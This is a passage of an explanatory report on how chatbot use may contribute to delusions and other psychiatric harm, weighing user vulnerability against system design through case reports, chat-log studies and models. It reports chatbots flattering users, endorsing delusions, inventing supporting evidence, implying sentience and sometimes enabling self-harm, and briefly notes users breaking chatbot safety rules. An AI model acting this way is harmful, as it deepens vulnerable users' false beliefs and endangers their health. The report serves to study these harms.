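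The evidence that group programmes do harm is weaker than this account suggests. Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, re-examined the studies and found other explanations for most of the results. In the Adolescent Transitions Program, parents saw no worsening. Teenagers in the groups said they smoked more, but breath tests did not confirm a significant difference, and part of the control group had not been assigned at random. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, counsellors chose which boys went to camp, perhaps because those boys were already doing badly. The boys who got the most attention also fared worst, perhaps only because counsellors spent more time on the hardest cases. Sarma's warning about heavy chatbot use is open to the same objection. Weiss and colleagues also ran 18 new statistical tests on the wider literature,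 and 17 did not support the idea that group treatment does harm or involves deviancy training.

This seriously weakens the claim about treatment groups, but it weakens the parallel with chatbots much less, because Weiss and colleagues find the evidence for deviancy training outside treatment convincing. They doubt that a group session adds much to what delinquent teenagers already get from their friends. Suppose a group meets for 90 minutes a week. A teenager who is awake for 16 hours a day and spends a third of that time with peers is with them for about 37 hours a week, so the session adds about 4%. Adults are also present to interrupt the boasting.

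Unlike members of the weekly group, someone with a budding delusion is likely to get most of their agreement from the chatbot rather than from the people around them. Friends and family mostly disagree or change the subject. A person who spends three hours a night with a flattering chatbot gets 21 hours of agreement a week, possibly the only agreement they get, with no one supervising. Weiss and colleagues reason that an activity has a real effect when it gives people something they would not find elsewhere. By that reasoning, the chatbot can cause harm even if the weekly group does not.

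### Person and system in hospital safety

Medicine has also debated whether to blame individuals or the conditions around them. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) described two ways of explaining hospital accidents. In the person approach, errors come from forgetful, careless or reckless staff, and the remedies are retraining, discipline and shame. In the system approach, people make mistakes everywhere, and the task is to explain why the hospital's defences let the error through. Reason granted that blaming individuals is more satisfying, and observed that it also suits managers because it separates the unsafe act from the institution's responsibility.

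Reason had two main arguments against blaming individuals. Good staff make some of the worst mistakes, and the same circumstances tend to provoke the same mistakes in different people. He thought most accidents combined two kinds of failure. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient, such as giving the wrong drug. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, and they can go unnoticed for years. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

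Hospitals that took this seriously changed things other than their staff. *Five Years After To Err Is Human* (Leape and Berwick, 2005) looks back at the American report that made patient safety a public issue. Its clearest example is concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if someone injects it by mistake. Hospitals took it off the shelves of nursing units, where a tired nurse could pick up the wrong vial, and fewer patients died. Overall progress was "frustratingly slow", in Leape and Berwick's words, quoted in the Commonwealth Fund's summary of the article (2005).

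Infections from catheters, the tubes that deliver drugs into a vein, fell more sharply. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports the effects of a package of precautions in intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. According to AHRQ's *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The researchers compared the units with their own earlier rates, so other improvements may have contributed.

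Patients in intensive care differ greatly in how easily they catch infections. The programme did not need to identify the susceptible patients or make them less susceptible. It is the best reason to take the system view of chatbots seriously, because it shows that a service can prevent a great deal of harm without changing the differences between people.

Reason's argument needs some adjustment to fit chatbots, because his "person" is the nurse or doctor who makes the error, whereas the person some blame for chatbot harm is the user, who is in the patient's place. Blaming the user is therefore harsher than anything in the person approach, and resembles blaming a patient for reacting badly to a drug. A single bad reply is closer to the nurse's error, and Reason's point applies well to it. In his comparison, developers who correct one dangerous answer at a time are swatting mosquitoes while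 the swamp remains. The swamp would be the decisions behind those answers, such as training on users' approval or releasing a version like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users too much.

Users can still contribute to the accident. Some deliberately get a chatbot to break its safety rules, much as the operators at Chernobyl switched off their safety systems. James Reason counted the operators' actions as an active failure but still asked why the plant had been so vulnerable to them.

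The system approach also depends on people reporting near misses. This is harder with chatbots because a user in a delusional spiral thinks the conversation is going well, whereas a nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug knows it. Companies would have to look for near misses themselves and count them per hour of conversation, as hospitals count infections per day of catheter use.

### Chatbots as unprescribed treatment

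People use chatbots as a kind of treatment. In the surveys that Diel and colleagues cite, between 24% and 48.7% of users of large language models had turned to them for their mental health. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, cite documented cases in which a companion chatbot eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. But they also argue that the help itself can do damage, and they borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" from philosophy for weakness that an attempt to help creates or worsens.

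Validation, warmth and constant availability can each go wrong in this way. A chatbot that validates a frightened user's feelings may end up confirming the false belief behind them. Its warmth may ease loneliness while taking the place of people who could have relieved it for good. Because it is always available, its conversations have no set end, unlike appointments. Xu and colleagues stress that each reply can be kind and sensible. The harm builds up over many exchanges, so a reviewer who checks replies one by one may find nothing to correct. They also don't think that making chatbots colder would solve the problem, because people in distress can suffer from being rebuffed and some would move to services with fewer safeguards. Illich similarly suspected that remedies for iatrogenic harm in medicine tend to produce more of it.

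The obvious objection is that a general chatbot is not a treatment. A doctor has a duty of care towards the patient, makes a diagnosis and follows a plan. ChatGPT was helping Eugene Torres with spreadsheets before it advised him about ketamine. Weiss and colleagues hold that a summer camp nobody designed as treatment cannot have iatrogenic effects, even if it harms the boys who attend. By that strict standard, chatbot harm is iatrogenic only when the product is a therapy tool.

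This settles what to call the harm but not what caused it. If the camp made the boys worse, it did so whatever the harm is called. The lack of a duty of care affects who is liable, but the lack of a diagnosis and treatment plan gives more reason to worry that the system causes harm. Doctors use a diagnosis to identify who should not have a drug, and a plan to set the dose and decide when to stop. Users of a general chatbot decide for themselves how much to use it, and nobody checks whether it suits them.

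Diel and colleagues point out that earlier reviews of chatbots in mental health mostly covered purpose-built tools, often supervised by clinicians, while much of the reported harm, including the suicides and delusions, comes from people using general chatbots on their own. Good results from supervised trials are therefore weak evidence that the chatbots most people use are safe, just as a drug that is safe on a hospital ward may not be safe when sold over the counter. Users may not see the difference. Some researchers warn of a "therapeutic misconception", in which simulated empathy, or a label such as "compassionate", leads people to overrate the care they are getting.

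A better objection is that the user partly creates the "treatment". Unlike a pill's contents, a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and another user might have had an ordinary conversation with the same system. But patients also help shape all talking treatments, as the boys did their conversations, and researchers have still run trials of debriefing. They compare outcomes for people who are offered the session with outcomes for people who are not, and each patient's contribution is part of the result.

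A harm can be iatrogenic even if only some people are susceptible to it. Penicillin is harmless to most people but can kill someone who is allergic to it. Doctors say that the penicillin caused the reaction, and they also ask about allergies before prescribing it. Xu and colleagues expect the effects of chatbots to vary in the same way, so that one sympathetic sentence may console one user, trap another and harden a third user's delusion. The modest version of the system view therefore holds that the chatbot causes susceptible users harm that would not otherwise have happened. The bolder version holds that it substantially raises the risk for nearly everyone. The trials of debriefing do not support the bolder version, since the clearest damage was among people who were already the most distressed.

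The people most easily harmed may also not be the ones who seem most troubled. Dishion and colleagues concluded that high-risk teenagers were the most easily harmed by being grouped together. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001), in *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects*, then found that within a high-risk group the programme had the worst effect on those who had so far been least delinquent, perhaps because they had the most delinquent behaviour left to learn. If chatbots work in a similar way, a company that protects only its visibly troubled users may leave out those who are most easily harmed.

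## The view that predisposition and exposure combine

In the trials of debriefing, the same session left some people worse off and did others no measurable harm. Psychiatrists usually explain such differences with a diathesis-stress model, in which a disorder appears when a predisposition meets enough stress. Most people would accept that outline for chatbots, but they disagree about whether a user with little or no predisposition is safe, and whether a user's vulnerability stays the same during a conversation.

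### From Meehl to Zubin and Spring

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an early version of the model in *Schizotaxia, Schizotypy, Schizophrenia* (1962), an address to the American Psychological Association. He imagined a $1,000 bet on picking out someone whom psychiatrists would diagnose with schizophrenia, without using any fact about that person's behaviour. He thought the only way to get better than even odds was to choose someone whose identical twin had the disorder. Later twin studies mostly put those odds below even, which leaves more room for other causes.

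Meehl inferred that some people inherit a defect in the working of their nerve cells, which he named schizotaxia. All of them develop an unusual personality, but schizophrenia appears only in a minority who also have other inherited weaknesses and a bad upbringing. Meehl described this as a statistical interaction, in which nothing else a person inherits or goes through can lead to schizophrenia if the defect is absent.

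He illustrated the point with an imaginary society obsessed with fine distinctions of colour, where some colour-blind people break down under the shame of their mistakes. Their therapists could describe each patient's shame and family troubles accurately and still miss the gene the patients shared.

A necessary predisposition does not make the other causes unimportant. In the imaginary society, for example, people could stop punishing mistakes about colour. Meehl warned against dismissing the other causes in this way, and Lewontin later gave a similar warning about heritable traits.

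Meehl thought the most important stressor pushing predisposed people into illness was probably the "schizophrenogenic mother", an idea that psychiatrists later abandoned. The general model remained in use because it does not depend on any particular stressor, so its success elsewhere in psychiatry is not evidence that chatbots are a stressor.

In 1977, Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring published the version that became standard. As Demke summarises it in *The Vulnerability-Stress-Model* (2022), vulnerability is a lasting trait, and the more of it a person has, the less stress it takes to bring on an episode. Zubin and Spring compared the person to a rope under load. A frayed rope breaks under a light load, but any rope will break if the load is heavy enough. In Meehl's version, by contrast, some people would never have an episode, however much stress they faced.

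### Adding and multiplying

Two simple formulas make this difference precise. Let *d* be a person's predisposition and *s* the stress on that person, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The first formula adds them and sets a threshold:

disorder if *d* + *s* ≥ 10.

The second multiplies them:

disorder if *d* × *s* ≥ 20.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and I have chosen them so that the formulas agree about most people.

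| Person | *d* | *s* | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low predisposition, low stress | 1 | 1 | 2, well | 1, well |
| High predisposition, low stress | 8 | 1 | 9, well | 8, well |
| High predisposition, moderate stress | 8 | 3 | 11, ill | 24, ill |
| Low predisposition, high stress | 1 | 10 | 11, ill | 10, well |

The sum and the product give different results only for the last person, who has little predisposition and is under extreme stress. Under the sum, this person falls ill, but under the product they would need a stress of 20, twice the top of the scale, and someone with no predisposition could never fall ill. In the simplest model of this kind, which Quaedflieg and Smeets (2012) call "dichotomous interactive" in *Stress Vulnerability Models*, even severe stress causes no disorder without the predisposition.

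If the effects of predisposition and exposure multiply, a sufficiently robust user could talk to the most flattering chatbot for months without harm, whereas if they add, enough exposure could harm anyone. Torous doubts that a chatbot is likely to induce psychosis in someone with no risk factors, which fits the multiplicative model better.

The two formulas are similar, however, because taking logarithms turns the product rule into log *d* + log *s* ≥ log 20, which is also a sum with a threshold. Among people with at least some predisposition, the choice between adding and multiplying is therefore partly a choice of scale. The rules still differ for people with zero predisposition, whom no exposure can harm under the product rule but enough exposure can harm under the sum rule. The factual question is whether some people have so little predisposition that no realistic exposure can harm them.

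A statistical interaction does not answer this question, because the sum rule also produces one. In the table, raising stress from 1 to 3 makes the person with high predisposition ill, but it would leave someone with a predisposition of 1 well. Researchers who find that a flattering chatbot does more harm to vulnerable users have not shown that other users are immune. To show that, they would have to study robust users with very heavy exposure, who are rare.

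Even for ordinary depression and anxiety, data may not show how vulnerability and stress combine. *Models of stress, vulnerability and affective disorder* reports a follow-up of a national cohort at age 36. The vulnerability factors included financial hardship for both sexes, childhood risk for women and unemployment for men. If vulnerability matters only under stress, vulnerable people without stress should have few symptoms. They did, but only when the analysis left out people with chronic disorders. Vulnerability might therefore matter only under stress, with something else explaining the chronic cases, or the effects of vulnerability and stress might simply add up. A study of chatbots would also have to decide whether to include users who were already ill.

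### When the predisposition shapes the exposure

Both formulas treat predisposition and stress as separate quantities. Monroe and Simons pointed out in *Diathesis-stress theories in the context of life stress research* (1991) that researchers usually ignored how the predisposition affects a person's life, which biased their measurements of stress. For example, someone prone to depression may lose friends or a job because of it. A count of stressful events then partly measures the predisposition, and can make stress look more harmful than it is. Meehl had noticed a related problem in families, where a mother might both pass on the gene and provide the difficult upbringing.

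Hours of chatbot use have the same defect, because people who scored high for psychosis risk in Buck and Maheux's survey were also heavier users. Randomly assigning people to systems would avoid the problem.

Monroe and Simons also argued that better measures of stress require researchers to specify which circumstances interact with which predisposition. "Heavy chatbot use" is too vague by that standard, since it covers both a programmer who uses a chatbot all day for work and a widow who stays up all night talking to one.

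### People who gain most and lose most

The models so far treat a predisposition only as a liability. In *Beyond diathesis stress* (2009), Belsky and Pluess proposed differential susceptibility, the idea that some people are instead more sensitive to their surroundings in general. Bad conditions harm these people more than they harm others, and good conditions also help them more.

A simple formula for it is

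change in wellbeing = sensitivity × quality of the environment,

where quality can be negative or positive. Suppose a flattering chatbot has a quality of −2 and a well-designed one +2. A person with a sensitivity of 1 loses 2 with the first and gains 2 with the second. A person with a sensitivity of 4 loses 8 or gains 8. In an ordinary diathesis-stress model, the second person would lose more with the bad system but gain no more than anyone else with the good one.

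The evidence comes mostly from children. Wikipedia (2011) summarises a study of 761 children aged four and a half. Those who had been difficult infants had the most behaviour problems if their childcare was poor and the fewest if it was good. The study did not assign children to good or poor care, so differences between families may explain part of the result.

If some chatbot users are sensitive in this way, barring them from chatbots to protect them would also exclude the people chatbots could help most. Such a rule might well have excluded the isolated students whose suicidal thoughts eased when they talked to a companion chatbot. A study can detect this pattern only if it includes a system good enough to help people. Comparing a flattering chatbot with a slightly less flattering one would show which users are harmed most, but it could not identify those who might benefit from a better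 system.

### The serotonin-transporter gene

For some years, psychiatry seemed to have a model example of a predisposition combining with stress. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported on 847 young New Zealanders followed since early childhood. They studied the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns the chemical messenger serotonin to nerve cells after its release. The gene has a short and a long version. Among people who had experienced four or more stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as losing a job or a home, 33% of those with at least one short copy had recently been depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. Among people with no such events, the gene made little difference.

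The group with the 17% rate contained only about 40 people, seven of them depressed, because about 15% of participants had been through that many events and about 31% had two long copies. Three more cases of depression would have raised the rate to about a quarter.

In 2009, Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants and found that stressful events predicted depression, but the serotonin-transporter gene did not, either alone or in combination with stress. A larger review in 2011, which included more varied studies, did find evidence for the interaction. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes most often studied in connection with depression, including the serotonin-transporter gene, in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants affected depression, alone or in combination with adversity, and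 as a group the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

The failure also weakened part of the case for differential susceptibility. *Vulnerability genes or plasticity genes?* (Belsky, Jonassaint and colleagues, 2009) had reinterpreted findings of this kind as signs that the supposed vulnerability genes make people more responsive to good conditions as well as bad ones. That reinterpretation loses its basis if the gene does not change how people respond to stress. The evidence from studies of children's temperament does not depend on the gene.

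Small samples are especially unreliable for estimating an interaction because it is a difference between two differences. To estimate it, researchers divide their participants into four groups instead of two, which doubles the margin of error. Detecting an interaction as large as a simple effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. With too few people, the interactions that reach statistical significance are mostly flukes or exaggerations, and these are the results most likely to be published.

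Even a very large interaction would be hard to detect among chatbot users. In the hypothetical example from earlier in this report, the four groups had risks of 1, 2, 5 and 30 per 10,000 users a year. The fourth risk would be 6 if the effects simply added up. Researchers would need roughly 5,000 people in each group, or 20,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that interaction within a year. If the fourth risk were 12, still twice what addition predicts, they would need about 175,000 in all.

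Stress remained a good predictor of depression throughout, but the claim about who was especially sensitive to it did not hold up. Similarly, flattering chatbots might prove harmful while the first confident descriptions of vulnerable users prove wrong.

### Chatbots as a source of stress

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, apply Zubin and Spring's model to chatbots and propose several stressors. Because a chatbot is available at any hour, users may lose sleep. Emotionally charged exchanges may keep them agitated and add to the wear that repeated stress causes in the body. As the chatbot replaces other company, users lose the people who would have contradicted them. A chatbot that keeps endorsing a suspicion can also strengthen it, whereas in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis a therapist gently helps the patient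 test such a belief.

Only some of these are stressful in the usual sense. Losing sleep strains the body, but praise for one's theory of the universe is pleasant. If flattery does harm, it does so by changing what the user believes, so a user could be harmed while feeling wonderful, and researchers who measured only distress would miss the harm.

Hudon and Stip suggest testing whether the effect of the dose of chatbot use depends on the user's vulnerability. They do not claim that chatbots have been shown to cause psychosis. Their measures of dose are hours of use, frequency of use at night and emotional involvement. Their measures of vulnerability are past trauma, poor sleep and schizotypy, a tendency towards unusual perceptions and beliefs. This is the right kind of study, but researchers could repeat the mistake made with the serotonin gene. Three measures of dose and three of vulnerability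 make nine possible interactions. If none were real and the tests were independent, researchers would still have a 37% chance of finding at least one at the usual 5% significance level. They should choose the combination they expect to matter before they see the data.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed sequence in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. A user starts with work or study and finds the chatbot competent. The conversation moves on to personal or philosophical matters, especially if the user is lonely or under strain. Less afraid of being judged, the user shares odd ideas they might have kept from a friend. The chatbot agrees and sometimes invents supporting facts, and the user begins to attach deep meaning to coincidences. Tiredness and long hours spent alone make this worse. Olisaeloka and colleagues stress that the sequence is only a matter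 of probability, and that illness may come first and drive the heavy use.

Invented facts are an important addition to agreement. A friend who supplies false evidence for a suspicion gives even a careful thinker a reason to believe it, which a friend who only says "you may be right" does not.

The case literature fits this view but can't confirm it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 sources and found that earlier psychiatric illness, drug use, poor sleep and long sessions recurred. The sources include opinion articles and reviews as well as patients' histories, so 35 is not a count of patients. More seriously, reports of people who came to harm leave out people who had the same predisposition or the same conversations and stayed well. Without them, there is no way to tell whether the harm required both.

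Demke makes a related criticism of Zubin and Spring, who reviewed the difficulties of explaining schizophrenia by biology alone or by environment alone and concluded that it must result from the two together. But a combination of two incomplete explanations is not necessarily correct. Similarly, the weakness of the pure user view and the pure system view is not evidence for a combined view of chatbot harm.

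### When the conversation changes the person

Demke mainly objects that the model still places the fault in the individual. Zubin and Spring discussed social hardship, but mainly as something that exposes an existing weakness, and they held that only drugs could alter that weakness. Demke bases this objection on a close reading of their article, so it concerns how they framed the problem and does not show that their predictions fail. Still, a company could use the same framing to treat its chatbot as a mere trigger.

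A stronger version of the combined view drops the assumption that vulnerability is fixed. Under the sum rule, with its threshold of 10, a user with a predisposition of 2 whose chatbot adds a stress of 5 every week has a total of 7, and stays well indefinitely if the predisposition is fixed. But if each week of lost sleep and lost company raises the user's vulnerability by 1, the total reaches 10 in the fourth week and the user falls ill. A psychiatrist who examined the user then would find a vulnerability of 5 and might assume that the user had always been that fragile, when three of those five points came from using the chatbot.

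Abesadze and colleagues summarise a case in which something like this may have happened. A 19-year-old man in treatment for a first psychotic episode talked for several hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah. It endorsed his fear of medication, and he did not take his tablets as prescribed. His doctors saw an illness that seemed not to respond to treatment. He improved after they gave him long-acting injections, taught him about psychosis, worked to reduce the harm from his chatbot use and helped him rebuild contact with other people. It is impossible to say which of these changes helped because they were made together. But stopping an antipsychotic drug is a well-known cause of relapse, so the conversations had probably made him more vulnerable to harm.

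### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how such a change could build up from one message to the next. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The process they propose has these steps:

1. A user mentions a worry, such as a suspicion about colleagues. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats it as reasonable.
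2. The reply is fluent and confident, so the user takes it as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. People tend to underestimate how much chatbots flatter them.
3. The user states the suspicion more firmly. A chatbot receives the whole conversation so far each time it produces a reply, and adapts to it, so the firmer statement makes a more suspicious reply likely.
4. Meanwhile the user comes to feel that the chatbot understands them, and sees less of other people. Fewer objections reach the user, and the next round starts from a stronger belief.

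They tested the central steps in a simulation. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user saying that the team had not invited them to lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.450 for the user's effect on the chatbot and 0.374 for the chatbot's effect on the user.

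Mutual influence of this size does not necessarily produce a spiral. As a rough illustration, let *U* and *C* be the user's and the chatbot's paranoia above its normal level, and suppose that each keeps a fraction *r* of its own paranoia from one turn to the next:

next *U* = *r* × *U* + 0.374 × *C*

next *C* = *r* × *C* + 0.450 × *U*

After a few turns, each further turn multiplies both quantities by *r* + √(0.374 × 0.450), or about *r* + 0.41. If *r* is below 0.59 the paranoia dies away, and if it is above 0.59 the paranoia grows. The same chatbot could therefore leave one user unaffected and make another, whose suspicions fade a little more slowly, increasingly paranoid. A sleepless night or a quarrel with a friend could also turn a stable conversation into an escalating one if it made the user's suspicions fade more slowly during the exchange.

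The simulation is weak evidence about people because one model played both user and chatbot and graded the result, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and they call much of their proposal speculative. The fourth step is the least certain. In a study they cite, people's answers to general-knowledge questions shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious mattered less. This suggests that users may not need to feel befriended to be misled.

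The loop account also allows for lasting differences between people. Dohnány and colleagues expect people who already have mental health problems to face the greatest danger. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion who can't reject them. But the researchers think the same mechanism probably affects other users in subtler ways.

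### Layers, situations and the fixed trait

Philosophers who study research ethics had already questioned whether vulnerability is something a person has. In 2009 Florencia Luna proposed thinking of "layers, not labels". As Xu and colleagues describe her account, people are vulnerable to something in particular, in relation to someone, under certain conditions. Each condition is a layer, and layers can come and go. Eugene Torres stopped taking sleeping pills, took more ketamine and broke with his family, all on the chatbot's advice. Treating each of these as a separate layer is more informative than labelling him "mentally fragile".

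Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish vulnerabilities by their source. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human, since everyone has a body that can fail and feelings that others can hurt. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as bereavement, poverty or isolation. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from attempts to help. None of the three is a diathesis in Meehl's sense, which is a lasting defect that some people have and others lack.

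Xu and colleagues build on both ideas. They argue that developers and regulators should think in terms of a "vulnerability situation", a combination of four things that makes serious harm more likely:

- the user's condition, including mood, health and history with the system
- the content of the conversation, such as a request to confirm a suspicion
- the direction in which the relationship is moving, for instance towards excluding other people
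- the technical and commercial setting, such as a memory that persists between conversations or incentives to keep people engaged

The same user can then be safe in one conversation and at risk in the next. The risks also differ by situation. In a cognitive situation, the user's beliefs are at risk, and the chatbot should put accuracy before agreement. In a relational situation, the user is becoming attached, and the chatbot should avoid endearments and any claim to understand the user as no one else can. Xu and colleagues also describe physical, emotional and autonomy situations. In autonomy situations, users hand over their decisions to the chatbot. One conversation can involve several of these situations at once.

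The two versions of the combined view disagree about whether vulnerability is a lasting trait. Meehl, like Zubin and Spring, treats it as one and lets the stress vary. Xu and colleagues deny that people carry vulnerability with them at all. That seems too strong, because twin studies show that some differences in the risk of psychosis are lasting. People may also differ in how quickly a flattering chatbot makes them vulnerable, which would itself be a trait. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that vulnerability has a lasting part and a part that the conversation can change.

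An experiment could test that claim without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Researchers would randomly assign people to use either a flattering chatbot or a careful one for a month, then give everyone the same short conversation with a third chatbot that defends a harmless falsehood. If vulnerability is fixed, the two groups should be equally easy to persuade. If the flattered group is easier to persuade, the earlier conversations have changed them.

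Vulnerability situations would be much harder to study. Even if each of the four elements had only three levels, there would be 81 combinations, and research on the serotonin gene shows how hard it is to establish an interaction between just two factors. Some elements are also invisible in the conversation, since a user may never mention that they have not slept or that a friend has stopped calling. If researchers identify a vulnerability situation only after someone has come to harm, the theory is as circular as inferring a hidden weakness from a breakdown.

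Xu and colleagues reply in part that a chatbot can recognise when a user is asking it to confirm a persecutory belief, and respond to that, without diagnosing the user. They admit that their framework describes what systems ought to do, and that current systems can't reliably do it.

Xu and colleagues reject rules that depend only on which group a user belongs to, but they accept that group membership remains useful, above all for minors. A child may have thousands of pleasant conversations with a chatbot and learn from them to expect a companion who never disagrees and never needs anything. No single message would reveal the problem, so the user's age is the only warning available. Xu and colleagues would therefore use age to decide how cautious a chatbot should be from the start, then adjust its replies to the situation.

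## Whether people with no known weakness can be harmed

If vulnerability can come and go with a person's circumstances, a chatbot might also harm people whom no doctor would have called vulnerable. Confirming such a case requires knowing what the person was like before the conversations began, which records of harmed users seldom include. Most of the people in those records also apparently had a psychiatric diagnosis or said they had one. Experiments on ordinary adults and a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly come closer to answering the question.

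### Psychiatric notes from Denmark

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues later searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT.

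The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions had worsened in 11. Six had more suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five with eating disorders had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. The notes also described 32 cases of apparent benefit, in which patients had used a chatbot to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely.

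The 38 patients are about 7 in every 10,000, but this is not a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so many cases probably went unrecorded, and some of the 38 might have got worse anyway. Aarhus University's *New research* attributes the rise in notes of possible harm over time partly to greater awareness among staff. The sample also consists entirely of psychiatric patients. A previously healthy person could enter it only by becoming ill enough to need psychiatric care, so the study provides little evidence about users with no known weakness.

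### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the woman mentioned earlier who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The woman, referred to as Ms. A, was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models work. Her doctors had her chat logs, so they could trace how the delusion formed.

A woman started using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. During another sleepless night, she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging.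 As she grew more convinced, it assured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her. The delusions cleared with medication, and she went home after a week.

Ms. A had no history of psychosis, but she did have known weaknesses. Besides the sleeplessness, prescribed stimulant and magical thinking mentioned earlier, she had diagnoses of major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took an antidepressant. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis that lack of sleep had helped to bring on.

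Three months later she fell ill again. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she had lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The delusion about her brother returned, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say this supports the possibility that the chatbot's part was coincidental. The relapse shows that she could become psychotic without much encouragement, but it is weak evidence about the first episode. When she relapsed, she already had a delusion to return to, which a chatbot had helped to build, and she was no longer taking the drug that had ended it.

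Joseph Pierre said in an interview for PBS's *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots* that both new and worsened psychosis occur, but that worsening is probably much more common.

### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who had come to harm, by their own account or their family's. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

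They wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of message, had a language model label every message in the logs, and checked a sample of the labels by hand. The table gives some of the main results. Each share is an average across the 19 users, so the two who supplied 48% of all the messages count no more than the others.

| Content of the message | Share of that speaker's messages | Labels upheld in the hand check |
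|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot raises themes such as awakening or consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The hand check was small, but it suggests that some figures are much more reliable than others. The raters rejected most of the "grand significance" labels they saw, so the real share could be well under half of the reported 37.5%. They confirmed most of the labels for affirmation and claims of sentience.

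Several of these conversations began in ordinary ways. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. In another log, work on a screenplay led to a romantic attachment. After users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

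The logs also include 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of these and encouraged or enabled it after 9.9%. Only three users sent five or more such messages, so these percentages depend heavily on a few people.

Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, and people who talk to a chatbot for months and stay well might receive just as much praise. The researchers also had no medical records. In 15 of the 19 logs, the model labelled at least five messages as statements by the user that they had a mental disorder. But raters agreed with only six of the ten such labels they checked, the label includes self-diagnosis, and a user may have made the statement after the trouble began. We therefore can't tell from the logs how many of the 19 users were well at the start. Even if four were, someone who attributes the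 harm to the user could suppose that those four had an undetected weakness.

### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues avoid that difficulty by inventing a user with no weakness in reasoning. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs by exactly the amount that probability theory requires. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. In the model it is true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

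1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in line with their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that the claim is false says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing the evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
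4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

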